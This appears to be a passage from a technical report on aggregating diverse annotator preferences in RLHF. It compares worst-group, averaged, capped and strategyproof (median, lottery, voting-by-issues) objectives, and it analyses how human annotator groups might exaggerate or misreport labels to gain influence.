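Suppose the developer allows two clusters for 70 annotators. On one question, a majority of 40 favors the first answer 73% of the time, and a minority of 20 favors the second answer 73% of the time. On another question, both groups favor the first answer 73% of the time. The remaining 10 share the majority's honest view of the first question but agree among themselves to always pick the second answer on the other question.

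Clustering aims to make the labels as probable as possible. If everyone answers both questions once, giving the minority its own cluster lowers the log-likelihood by about 10.6 compared with fitting all three groups separately. Giving the coordinated 10 their own cluster lowers it by only 5.9, because mixing perfectly consistent labels with anyone else's sharply reduces the likelihood. The best fit therefore gives the coordinated 10 one of the two reward models and merges the minority with the majority. On the question that divides those two groups, the merged model favors the majority's answer. Expectation-maximization might not find this division, since it can settle on a worse fit depending on where it starts.

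Outsiders could also take over an existing cluster. Suppose two clusters have opposite preferences, each with a gap of 2, on many topics. An annotator then joins whichever cluster agrees with most of their labels, so an outsider can imitate a cluster's members on most topics and still vote against them on one.

If the cluster has 20 honest members who favor an answer 88% of the time, 16 such outsiders are enough to shift its labels on that topic to 51 to 49 against that answer. The cluster's reward model then leans slightly against the preference of its honest members. Small clusters are the most exposed, because a large population could easily supply 16 people.

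A developer can close this route by recording group membership in advance, although outsiders could still claim an identity that isn't theirs. Zhong and colleagues assume that each group's identity is known and persistent, and that nobody labels strategically.

### Why members of small groups have more leverage

The minimum uses one number from each group, regardless of the group's size. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues drew 80% of the preference data from one group and 20% from another, and their objective treated both groups equally. If each group has equal influence on training, a label from the smaller group has four times the influence of a label from the larger one, so a member of the smaller group gains more by misreporting.

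Wang and colleagues show that their max-min objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The optimization determines the weights $\lambda_u$, which add up to 1. If group $u$ has $n_u$ members and its reward is the average of their rewards, each member has an influence of roughly $\lambda_u/n_u$.

In the sliding choice between groups A and B, both weights are 1/2. Suppose A has 10 members, B has 1,000, and members can report scores directly. If one member of A understates their satisfaction by 1, A's average falls by 0.1 and the setting moves by 0.05 in A's favor. If a member of B does the same, the setting moves by only 0.0005 in B's favor. A small group may also find it easier to agree on a lie, and it needs fewer people to carry it out.

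Averaging the groups' scores with equal weight also gives members of small groups extra leverage, which disappears only if each group counts in proportion to its size. But adding an identical copy of a group never changes the minimum, so a bloc that managed to occupy two clusters with the same labels would gain nothing from the second. Under an equal-weight average, the bloc would count twice.

### Weights that follow training loss

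A developer can avoid the missing level altogether by asking how well the chatbot fits each group's labels instead of how satisfied the group is. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this by extending direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. For each label, write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other. The loss is

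$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The loss is low when training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. It depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the unknown constant cancels and the developer needs no zero point. The method minimizes the average loss of the group where that average is highest.

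Each group $g$ has a weight $\alpha_g$, and the weights add up to 1. At each step the algorithm draws a group with probability proportional to its number of labels, then draws one of those labels. It multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $\ell$ is the loss on that label, $N$ is the total number of labels and $N_g$ is the number from group $g$. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the chatbot on that label with a strength proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often. Because the multiplications accumulate, a group's weight depends on all its losses so far in training.

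Ramesh and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of the method with a squared-error loss. The weights rose for the two countries whose answers the model predicted worst at the start and fell for the other three. The researchers made the labels by pairing each country's most popular answer with another answer chosen at random, so the labels did not reflect strategic choices or disagreements within each country.

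With real annotators, those disagreements would raise a group's loss. If a group's members honestly prefer an answer by 2, they pick it 88% of the time, and even a model that predicts that rate exactly has an average loss of 0.365, while the loss for a group whose members always agree can be almost 0. Under this method, the difference would count as poor service to the first group.

### How noise buys weight and costs signal

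A group can therefore attract weight by making its labels harder to predict. Suppose its members always prefer the first answer but flip a share $f$ of their labels at random. The best possible prediction is then that they choose the first answer with probability $1-f$, which leaves an average loss of

$$H(f)=-f\ln f-(1-f)\ln(1-f)$$

Training cannot go below this floor. Each flipped label also pushes the chatbot the wrong way and cancels an honest one, so only $1-2f$ of the group's original pull toward its preferred answer remains. The last column below is for five groups that each start with a weight of 20%. It gives the weight a group that flips labels needs to pull the chatbot as strongly as it would at the start with honest labels.

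| Labels flipped | Loss floor | Signal kept | Weight needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 80% | 25% |
| 30% | 0.611 | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0% | Impossible |

This trade-off is this report's own derivation from the logistic loss. Ramesh and colleagues did not include flipped labels in their main experiments, so their results do not show whether the extra weight would be enough.

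Small lies work better than large ones in this calculation. With only two groups, each starting with a weight of 50%, a group could not gain at this stage by flipping 30% of its labels, because even a weight of 100% would give it a pull of 0.4, compared with 0.5 if it were honest. The extra weight also helps the group less as training continues. Once the chatbot predicts the flipped labels as well as possible, the group still has a high loss and a high weight, but its labels no longer push the chatbot in either direction.

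Random flipping also doesn't help when two groups disagree about a single question and the chatbot must treat both alike. If A always prefers one answer and B always prefers the other, the method leaves the chatbot favoring neither, with a loss of 0.693 for both groups. Every label then adds the same loss whichever answer it favors, so flipping some of A's labels changes neither A's loss nor the outcome.

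A could do better by adding noise only on questions it doesn't care about. Suppose half of each group's labels concern the disputed question and half concern unrelated questions that only that group answers. B labels its unrelated questions consistently, so the chatbot can learn them almost perfectly, while A labels its own at random. If $p$ is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A's answer to the disputed question, the two groups' losses are equal when

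$$\tfrac12(-\ln p)+\tfrac12(0.693)=\tfrac12\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)$$

The solution is $p=2/3$, up from 1/2 when A labels everything consistently. A keeps all of its signal on the question it cares about and gains weight from the unrelated ones. If unrelated questions made up three-quarters of each group's labels, $p$ would reach 8/9.

This calculation is also original and untested, and it assumes that the chatbot gives everyone the same answer to the disputed question. Ramesh and colleagues instead name the group in each prompt, so the chatbot can learn a different answer for each group. A's extra weight would then mainly help the chatbot fit A's labels, and would hurt B only to the extent that the two groups' answers still depend on the same parts of the model.

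## The case for keeping the worst-group objective

Supporters of the worst-group objective want training to respond to groups that appear badly served, because training with other objectives can serve a minority poorly even when all its labels are honest.

### How averaging treats honest minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that training a chatbot on pooled data must leave at least a minimum gap between that chatbot and the one that would suit a given group best. This minimum gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

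The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. The majority supplied 80% of the preference data and wanted positive reviews, while the minority supplied 20% and wanted short ones. Although a review can easily be both, the model trained with one reward model fitted to the pooled data wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were positive and short.

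In a larger test with annotators simulated by GPT-4, the researchers varied the ratio between two groups and measured how often a pooled reward model picked the answer each group preferred.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once one group was twice as large as the other, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would.

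The researchers also used such reward models to train Tulu2-7B, then asked GPT-4 to compare its answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. Judged by the preferences of the minority group (P1B), MaxMin-RLHF won 60.00% of comparisons, while pooled training with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority annotators won 45.08%. Part of this gap comes from the data, because the MaxMin-RLHF model appears to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. Pooled training with equal numbers won 51.97%, so the method itself accounts for about 8 points. MaxMin-RLHF also beat equal-ratio pooled training for the other five groups, by 0.8 to 3 points, but with only 50 prompts such small differences could be chance.

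A simpler remedy is to give each group equal total weight, whatever its size. Ramesh and colleagues compared this with their worst-group method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, in simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, repeated 20 times. When the groups differed only in size, equal weighting closed part of the gap. When they were the same size but one was harder to learn, equal weighting changed nothing, but the worst-group method still reduced the largest loss.

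Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from five countries, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They measured how often the model ranked a country's most popular answer above a randomly chosen alternative. Over five runs, worst-group training raised this accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the difference in loss between the best- and worst-served countries. They acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

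The labels in these experiments came from a sentiment classifier, a length count, GPT-4 and survey percentages, so nobody had a reason to lie. The results are good evidence that averaging can fail honest minorities, but they cannot show how much of the worst-group objective's benefit would remain if groups exaggerated. That also depends on whether real annotators would want to exaggerate.

### What newer methods add

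MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's rewards from that group's labels alone, so it has few labels to learn from when the group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review test and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The paper's own method learns useful features of answers from everyone's labels, then uses each group's labels to estimate how much that group values each feature.

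In a similar film-review test with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences. On school mathematics problems, it raised the score of a 5% minority from 0.14 to 0.29, but it did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF with minorities of 15% and 20%. Sharing features could also let one group's false labels distort the other groups' reward models, a risk the experiments did not examine.

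Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, soften the minimum so that every group keeps some influence. Their method tracks a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the group weights by

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

On survey questions, this improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over averaging. In most setups it also gave better overall results than the strict minimum.

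The formula still favors groups that report low rewards. If two groups have equal averages and one lowers its reported rewards by 0.1, its weight eventually rises from 50% to 73%. The method also lets each group score the chatbot's answers itself and send the developer only the scores, which keeps the group's data private. A dishonest group could therefore send falsely low scores, and the developer would have no labels to check them against.

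Brodkey and colleagues let the chatbot treat groups differently and compare each group's satisfaction with the most any single policy could give it. They object that Ramesh and colleagues' method controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss may still be far from its best result.

They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person. Training for the whole population left several subgroups less satisfied than serving the coffees at random. On average, the worst-served group could have been 1.28 times as satisfied as it was under population-wide training, compared with 1.12 times under random serving and 1.08 times under their method. If a chatbot can give the valley's farmers and fishers different answers, neither group has much reason to lie about the answers the other gets, but the conflict remains wherever everyone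 must get the same behavior.

Developers can also give priority to poorly represented people when they collect data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who can collect only 20% of labels from humans and uses AI to predict the rest. The method selects the questions whose answers should most improve the training labels, and it can favor people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

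Strengthening that priority helped the people it favors only slightly, raising label quality for the worst-represented tenth of people by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. Better predictions of where the AI would be wrong improved the same measure by at least 3 points over the strongest competing method. This kind of priority is hard to exploit because the method selects every question before it sees any answers, so nobody can attract more questions by answering erratically.

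These methods all assume the feedback is truthful. *TPO* (2026), which proposes another training method, criticizes standard worst-group training for assuming that each group's data distribution is fixed. The paper addresses ordinary variation within groups, but the assumption also fails when annotators change their labels because they know the objective.

### Why manipulability alone does not settle the choice

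Supporters of the worst-group objective can argue that the possibility of manipulation alone is not a reason to reject it, because groups could also manipulate the average. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that every rule it covers, except dictatorship, sometimes rewards lying.

In the earlier example with three chatbot styles, group A got its favorite, *b*, by reporting 0 for the compromise *a* and for B's favorite, *c*. The same lie works when the developer picks the style with the highest average score. It lowers the average for *a* from 0.6 to 0.3 and for *c* from 0.6 to 0.5, so *b* wins with its unchanged average of 0.55.

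Supporters have a stronger argument in the valley example. When the farmers lie and the chatbot must always give the same answer, the worst-group objective leaves the fishers with 0.375. The average objective gives them 0.375 even when everyone is honest, because the farmers' answer has the higher average. Switching to averaging to protect the fishers from the lie would therefore leave them just as badly off, even if the farmers told the truth.

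Using chance can remove the incentive to lie, but it can also leave a group worse off. If the developer picked either the farmers or the fishers at random and adopted that group's favorite, the fishers would get 0.4375 on average, compared with 0.5 under the worst-group objective with honest reports.

The theorem still allows some rules to be easier to exploit than others. In the three-style example, A can also get its favorite under the worst-group objective by dividing all its scores by ten, which requires little knowledge of B. Under averaging, the same lie makes B's favorite win and leaves A with 0.2. Choosing between the objectives therefore requires comparing how often each one rewards lying, how much a liar gains and how much the liar needs to know.

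### Mixing the worst-group and average objectives

Supporters can also limit a group's influence while continuing to favor the worst off. Ramesh and colleagues propose minimizing a mixture of the average loss and the largest loss:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi)+\chi\max_g L_g(\pi)$$

Here $L_g$ is group $g$'s loss, the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights that add up to 1, and $\chi$ ranges from 0 (the average objective) to 1 (the worst-group objective). If $\alpha_g$ is the weight a group would get from the worst-group part alone, its total weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g$. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi=0.5$, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues introduce the mixture because the strict worst-group objective can hurt average performance, and they leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

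The same mixture can apply to satisfaction scores. The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report, and none of the papers discussed here tests them on a trained model.

In the three-style example with $\chi=0.5$, the mixture stops A from getting its favorite through the easiest lie, which is to shrink all its scores. Dividing them by less than three leaves the compromise in place, and dividing them by more than three makes B's favorite win, because A's shrunken scores count for less in the average. A can still succeed by reporting 0 for both other styles, but such a lie is harder to find because it takes some knowledge of B's scores.

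The mixture also weakens the protection of groups that averaging neglects. When everyone in the valley is honest, the balanced answer scores 0.5 under the mixture and the farmers' answer scores $0.5625-0.1875\chi$, so the fishers get the balanced answer only if $\chi$ is above 1/3.

Mixing can even make lying easier. To change the result, the farmers have to lower their score for the balanced answer by more than 0.125 when $\chi=1$, but by just over 0.04 when $\chi=0.5$, because the average already favors their answer.

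### Capping group weights

A developer can instead cap each group's weight. If the cap is $1/k$, for a whole number $k$, the developer in effect maximizes the average satisfaction of the $k$ least-satisfied groups. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing public policies, describes a similar rule by Fan, Qi and Xu that maximizes the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of a population.

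Suppose there are ten groups and each group's weight is capped at 1/2, so training uses the two lowest reported scores. If one group falsely reports the lowest score, the group that is really worst off still gets half the weight, whereas under the strict minimum it could get none. Two lying groups could still reduce its weight to zero, though a developer could add a guaranteed minimum level of welfare for each group.

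When everyone is honest, the cap takes half the weight away from the worst-off group. Suppose a change would raise that group's satisfaction by 0.2 and lower the second-lowest group's by 0.3, without changing which two groups are lowest. The average of the two groups would fall, so the developer would reject the change even if it would help the group that is still worst off.

In the earlier sliding choice between groups A and B, neither caps nor mixing would change how much A gains by understating its satisfaction. The average satisfaction is the same at every setting, so adding it to the objective does not move the best setting. Both groups have a weight of 1/2 at that setting, so a cap above 1/2 has no effect.

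### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty that RLHF already uses limits every group's influence because it discourages large changes to the chatbot. Suppose the valley's chatbot starts by giving the balanced answer and the farmers' answer equally often. The table shows how often it gives the farmers' answer after worst-group training.

| Strength of the penalty | Everyone is honest | Farmers divide their scores by ten | Farmers subtract 0.375 |
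|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 22% | 56% | 92% |
| $\beta=1$ | 47% | 51% | 56% |

With a strong penalty, even the better lie moves the chatbot by only 9 percentage points. The penalty is especially effective against shrunken scores. Farmers who pretend to be nearly indifferent become the binding group, but they report such a small difference between the two answers that the developer has little reason to move away from the starting model. The penalty is less effective against subtracting the same amount from both scores, because that keeps the difference intact. Annotators often cannot express such a subtraction through pairwise labels, though they can use them to report shrunken scores.

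This protection hurts the fishers if the starting model already serves them badly. Suppose that model gives the farmers' answer 99% of the time and everyone reports honestly. Without a penalty, worst-group training would make the chatbot always give the balanced answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the chatbot would still give the farmers' answer 97% of the time, and with $\beta=1$, about 99% of the time.

Brodkey and colleagues provide a way to measure this loss. They compare the satisfaction a group's members would get from their individual favorites with the most that one permitted policy could give the group. They then split the shortfall into a part caused by disagreement within the group and a part caused by having to stay near the starting model. A developer could use the second part to see which groups a strong penalty holds back, but calculating it requires knowing the groups' true satisfaction.

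## The case for rules that remove the gain from exaggerating

Mixing objectives, capping weights and penalizing change all limit how much a group can shift the chatbot by exaggerating, but the group can still gain from doing so. Other researchers would replace the minimum with a rule that removes the gain altogether. Such rules exist, but some of their drawbacks can fall on the groups that the worst-group objective was meant to protect.

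### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose a town wants to build a library on a straight road. Three residents live at kilometers 4, 5 and 10, and each wants the library as close to home as possible. If the town builds at the median of the reported addresses, the library goes at kilometer 5. The resident at 10 would like it farther up the road, but claiming to live at 20 or at 1,000 changes nothing, because the middle address is still 5. The resident at 4 can move the median only by claiming to live beyond 5, which would push the library farther away. If the town instead used the average, which is 6.33 for the true addresses, the resident at 10 could move the library a third of a kilometer toward home for every kilometer of exaggeration.

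Hervé Moulin showed in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) that choosing the median of people's reported ideal points is strategyproof, meaning no one gains by lying, when the options lie on a line and each person likes options less the farther they are from their ideal point on either side. The rule stays strategyproof if the organizer adds fixed votes before anyone reports, which shifts the outcome toward one end. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only when people may rank the options in any order.

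Researchers call the library problem facility location. In its worst-group version, the town minimizes the distance for whoever ends up farthest away, so it builds at the midpoint between the two outermost addresses. With residents at 4 and 10, the library goes at 7 and each travels 3 kilometers. If the resident at 4 claims to live at −2, on the far side of the town square, the midpoint moves to 4. The library is then built at that resident's real address, and the other resident travels 6 kilometers.

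The model uses distance to represent dissatisfaction and assumes that dissatisfaction grows with distance at the same rate for everyone. People can therefore lie about which option they like best but not about how much they suffer. This makes strategyproof rules easier to achieve in the model than they would be for a chatbot.

### What a strategyproof rule costs the worst-off person

Researchers usually judge these rules by dividing the farthest resident's distance under the rule by the smallest that distance could have been if the town knew everyone's true address. They look for the arrangement of residents that makes this ratio largest.

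Without chance, the best possible ratio is 2. The town can achieve it by choosing one resident in advance and building wherever that person claims to live. With residents at 4 and 10, it might build at 4, so the resident at 10 travels 6 kilometers instead of 3. The ratio never exceeds 2, because two people who live within 3 kilometers of the best site live within 6 kilometers of each other.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) proved in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better. If one did, then for reported addresses of 4 and 10 it would have to build strictly between them, since any other site leaves someone at least 6 kilometers away. Suppose it builds at 7, and the second resident actually lives at 7. If that resident reports honestly, the rule has to build strictly between 4 and 7 for the same reason, so the resident could get the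 site moved to 7 by claiming to live at 10. The argument works for any site between 4 and 10.

Chance lowers the ratio to 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's Left-Right-Middle lottery builds at the leftmost address with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the resident at 4 is honest, the expected distance to the library is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac14\cdot 6+\tfrac12\cdot 3=3$$

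and after the claim to live at −2 it is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 6+\tfrac14\cdot 6+\tfrac12\cdot 0=3$$

For each kilometer of exaggeration, the midpoint moves half a kilometer closer to the resident's home and the leftmost site moves a full kilometer away. The midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen, so the two effects cancel on average. A report beyond −2 moves the midpoint past the resident's home, and further exaggeration makes the resident's average trip longer. The farthest resident travels 6 kilometers half the time and 3 kilometers otherwise, which averages 4.5 kilometers, or 1.5 times the minimum. No strategyproof lottery on a line can guarantee a lower ratio.

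The loss disappears if the town compares expected distances instead. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study a lottery that builds at the leftmost or rightmost address with equal probability. One resident always ends up 6 kilometers away, but before the draw both expect to travel 3 kilometers, as they would with the midpoint. The lottery is strategyproof, and its ratio is 1.

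This way of measuring suits a chatbot that alternates between behaviors over many conversations, since every group then experiences the average, but not one trained on the result of a single random draw. It also assumes that dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, so groups that prefer a compromise to a coin toss between extremes would be worse off under it.

### Disagreements with many dimensions

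People can disagree about a chatbot's length, tone and caution at once, so results for a single line have little bearing on such disagreements. For two people, adding a second dimension helps. *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon, 2026) describes a rule that draws a square with the two reported addresses at opposite corners, then builds at one of the other two corners, chosen by a coin toss. For residents at 4 and 10, the possible sites are 3 kilometers to either side of the road, at the midpoint between the two homes. Both residents travel 4.24 kilometers, which is √2 times the minimum.

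If the first resident claims to live at −2, the square grows and the possible sites move 6 kilometers off the road, so that resident travels 6 kilometers. The rule deters exaggeration by making the outcome worse for both people as their reported disagreement grows. Nguyễn and colleagues prove that √2 is the best possible ratio for two people, provided the rule doesn't depend on the map's origin, orientation or scale.

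Both 2026 papers prove that, with many people located in a plane, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio below about 1.605 for the expected distance of whoever ends up farthest away. For the largest of any one person's expected distances, Barak and Talgam-Cohen achieve a ratio of at most 1.598 by drawing a rectangle around all the addresses at a random angle and building at a random corner.

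As the number of dimensions grows, the best ratio approaches 2 by either measure. The proof starts with a crowd at a single point and moves its members one at a time to new points arranged evenly around it, in directions not used before. Under a strategyproof rule, such a move cannot bring the library closer, on average, to the point the person left, since otherwise someone who lived there could gain by claiming the new address. At least one of the new points then has a larger expected distance to the library than the old one had. After $k$ rounds, someone's expected distance to the library is about $\sqrt{k}$, although one site lies within about $\sqrt{k}/2$ of everyone.

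With many dimensions, no strategyproof rule guarantees the worst-off person much more than adopting one fixed person's favorite would. Taking the median separately in each dimension has a slightly worse guarantee, with a ratio of up to 2.41. These guarantees are for the worst-case arrangement of people, and the results for an actual population could be much better.

### Why a strategyproof method can miss the best compromise

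In facility location, everyone's preferences follow from an ideal point. When annotators can value answers in any way, strategyproof methods fall further short of the best possible result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof RLHF method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction.

Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite answer, which they value at 1. They all have the same second choice, which they value at 0.99, and they value every other answer at almost nothing. The shared second choice has an average value of 0.99. Any other answer satisfies at most one annotator, so its average is at most about 0.1.

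A strategyproof method cannot reliably find the shared second choice. Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that such a method must be a lottery over rules that each respond to only one annotator or choose from a fixed pair of answers. A rule that adopts one annotator's favorite never picks the shared second choice. A fixed pair might include it, but the developer must choose the pairs before seeing any labels. If hundreds of answers could be the shared second choice, the lottery almost never selects some of them, and the proof considers a case where one of those is the shared second choice.

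The theorem is about average satisfaction, but the example is just as bad for the worst-group objective. The lowest satisfaction cannot exceed the average, so at least one annotator can expect satisfaction of no more than about 0.1, whereas the compromise would have given everyone 0.99.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a method without strategyproofness can do very badly. In their example, nearly all the annotators want an answer that scores high on one feature. One annotator slightly prefers another answer, which also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, this annotator gets an averaging method by Zhong and colleagues to choose the second answer. Average satisfaction falls from near its maximum to almost zero. Both results describe worst cases, so a developer can't use them to predict the loss from real annotators.

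### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The $1/k$ bound assumes nothing about the answers or the annotators' preferences. By adding assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain a method that is approximately strategyproof and still aims for high average satisfaction. As in the valley example, satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The method, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

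1. For each annotator, it finds the weights that make that person's labels most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, it marks out a confidence set containing the other weights that the labels don't rule out. More labels make this set smaller.
3. It picks one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and takes the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible selection produces a collection of possible medians.
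4. It scores each policy using whichever possible median makes that policy look worst, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

The last step makes the method pessimistic. It steers the chatbot away from behavior that looks good only because the labels contain little information about it.

The guarantee against lying depends on what the paper calls a hyperrectangle assumption, which is that the chatbot can set each feature anywhere within its range regardless of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. Because only the sign of the median matters, something close to a majority vote settles each feature when information is perfect. An annotator who likes a feature therefore gains nothing by exaggerating how much.

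Real answers often break this assumption, because covering one topic fully leaves less room for another. The valley's two answers have features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), for drought and irrigation, and the chatbot cannot cover both topics fully. An original example shows how exaggeration can then pay again. Suppose three annotators have these weights and the developer knows the reported weights exactly:

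| | Drought | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, true weights | 1 | 0.3 |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third annotator | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Median if everyone is truthful | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Median if the first annotator reports 0 for irrigation | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With the truthful medians, the balanced answer (0.4) beats the farmers' answer (0.375). After the lie, the balanced answer drops to 0.35 and loses, and the first annotator's true satisfaction rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The annotator only had to change the size of a weight, not its sign.

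### How strong the method's guarantees are

When the assumption holds, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ gains at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of labels from each annotator and $C$ is a constant. The coefficient $\kappa_i$ is lower when the pairs that the annotator compared tell the developer more about every way the chatbot could behave. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound.

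The constant can be large because, in the proof, it includes a factor that grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible reward. The factor is about 5 if rewards can reach 1, and about 150 if they can reach 5. A developer would need very many labels before the formula gave a useful guarantee.

The remaining incentive comes from estimation error. An annotator who likes a feature only a little might worry that a few unlucky labels will make them appear to dislike it, and might exaggerate to be safe. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration does not weaken their guarantee on average satisfaction, because it makes the annotator's true direction easier to detect. The method therefore doesn't need to prevent all exaggeration, as long as annotators don't reverse their preferences.

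The shortfall from the best average satisfaction is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labels cover the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each of them has to give about four times as many labels to keep the second term from growing. These are theoretical results, and the paper does not test the method on a trained model.

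### How a median can abandon a minority

Suppose a chatbot has one adjustable feature, which the developer can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Nine annotators like the feature slightly, with a weight of 0.1, while the tenth strongly dislikes it, with a weight of −1. All ten report their weights honestly.

| Rule | Chosen setting | Each of the nine | The tenth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |
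| Average weight | −1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Highest minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median weight is 0.1, so the median rule gives the tenth annotator the worst possible outcome to benefit the others slightly. Even averaging would have favored the tenth annotator, whose loss outweighs the other nine people's gains. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't take into account how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere. Giving one vote to each group instead of each annotator would not help a group opposed by nine others.

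The example also shows a problem with the first term of the bound on average satisfaction. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of annotators grows, which is true if weights are spread symmetrically around the average. But in a large population with the same nine-to-one split, the median stays near 0.1 and the average near −0.01, however many annotators the developer adds. The method then keeps choosing the wrong setting, even judged by average satisfaction.

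### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues also use feature weights, but they don't address how to estimate those weights from noisy labels. They consider a model that answers many queries, each a choice between two options. A person's satisfaction is how much better the model's choices are for them than coin flips would be.

Under voting by issues, the developer uses each person's reported weights to work out which option that person would choose on each query, and counts that choice as a vote. The developer may combine the votes in any way that respects a unanimous vote and never makes an option less likely when it gains support. Since only the direction of each vote counts, exaggerating its strength achieves nothing. A person's total satisfaction is a sum over queries, and honest weights produce the person's best vote on each one, so no other report can serve the person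 better.

Deciding each query by majority would neglect the tenth annotator, just as the median does. The developer can instead choose each option with probability equal to its share of the votes, so an option with 90% support wins 90% of the time. This is called a *random dictatorship* because it has the same effect as drawing one person at random for each query and doing what that person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same satisfaction as this lottery, or come as close as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

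A random dictatorship gives minorities some influence, though not always much. If the developer picks one of the ten annotators at random and adopts their preferred setting, the tenth annotator can expect −0.8, compared with −1 under the median and 0 under the worst-group objective.

In the worst case, the random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible average satisfaction, however the developer sets each person's chance of being drawn. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that most others weakly oppose. With the ten annotators, the random dictatorship's average is −0.008, which is worse than coin flips would achieve, while the best possible average is 0.01.

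The analysis also shows that when training and real use involve the same mix of queries, pooled RLHF satisfies people exactly as well as a protocol that draws an annotator for each query and copies that person's choice. If annotators always choose the option they prefer, this protocol is voting by issues, and nobody gains by lying. If they sometimes choose the option they like less, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, an annotator can gain by pretending to be more certain. If everyone does this, the outcome moves toward that of a random dictatorship.

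### The cost with real preferences

To estimate the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted feature weights to real people's choices in four domains and calculated what share of the highest possible average satisfaction a random dictatorship would lose. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a query.

| Choices about | Average satisfaction lost | Majority margin |
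|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept everyone who had given at least 20 responses and described the answers with 15 features. The losses are substantial but far from the worst case, and smaller where people agree more.

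Some annotators would still have been worse off than with coin flips, as was also true under averaging and pooled RLHF. When people's choices were nearly consistent, satisfaction varied least from person to person under the random dictatorship, which counts in its favor for a developer who cares about the worst off.

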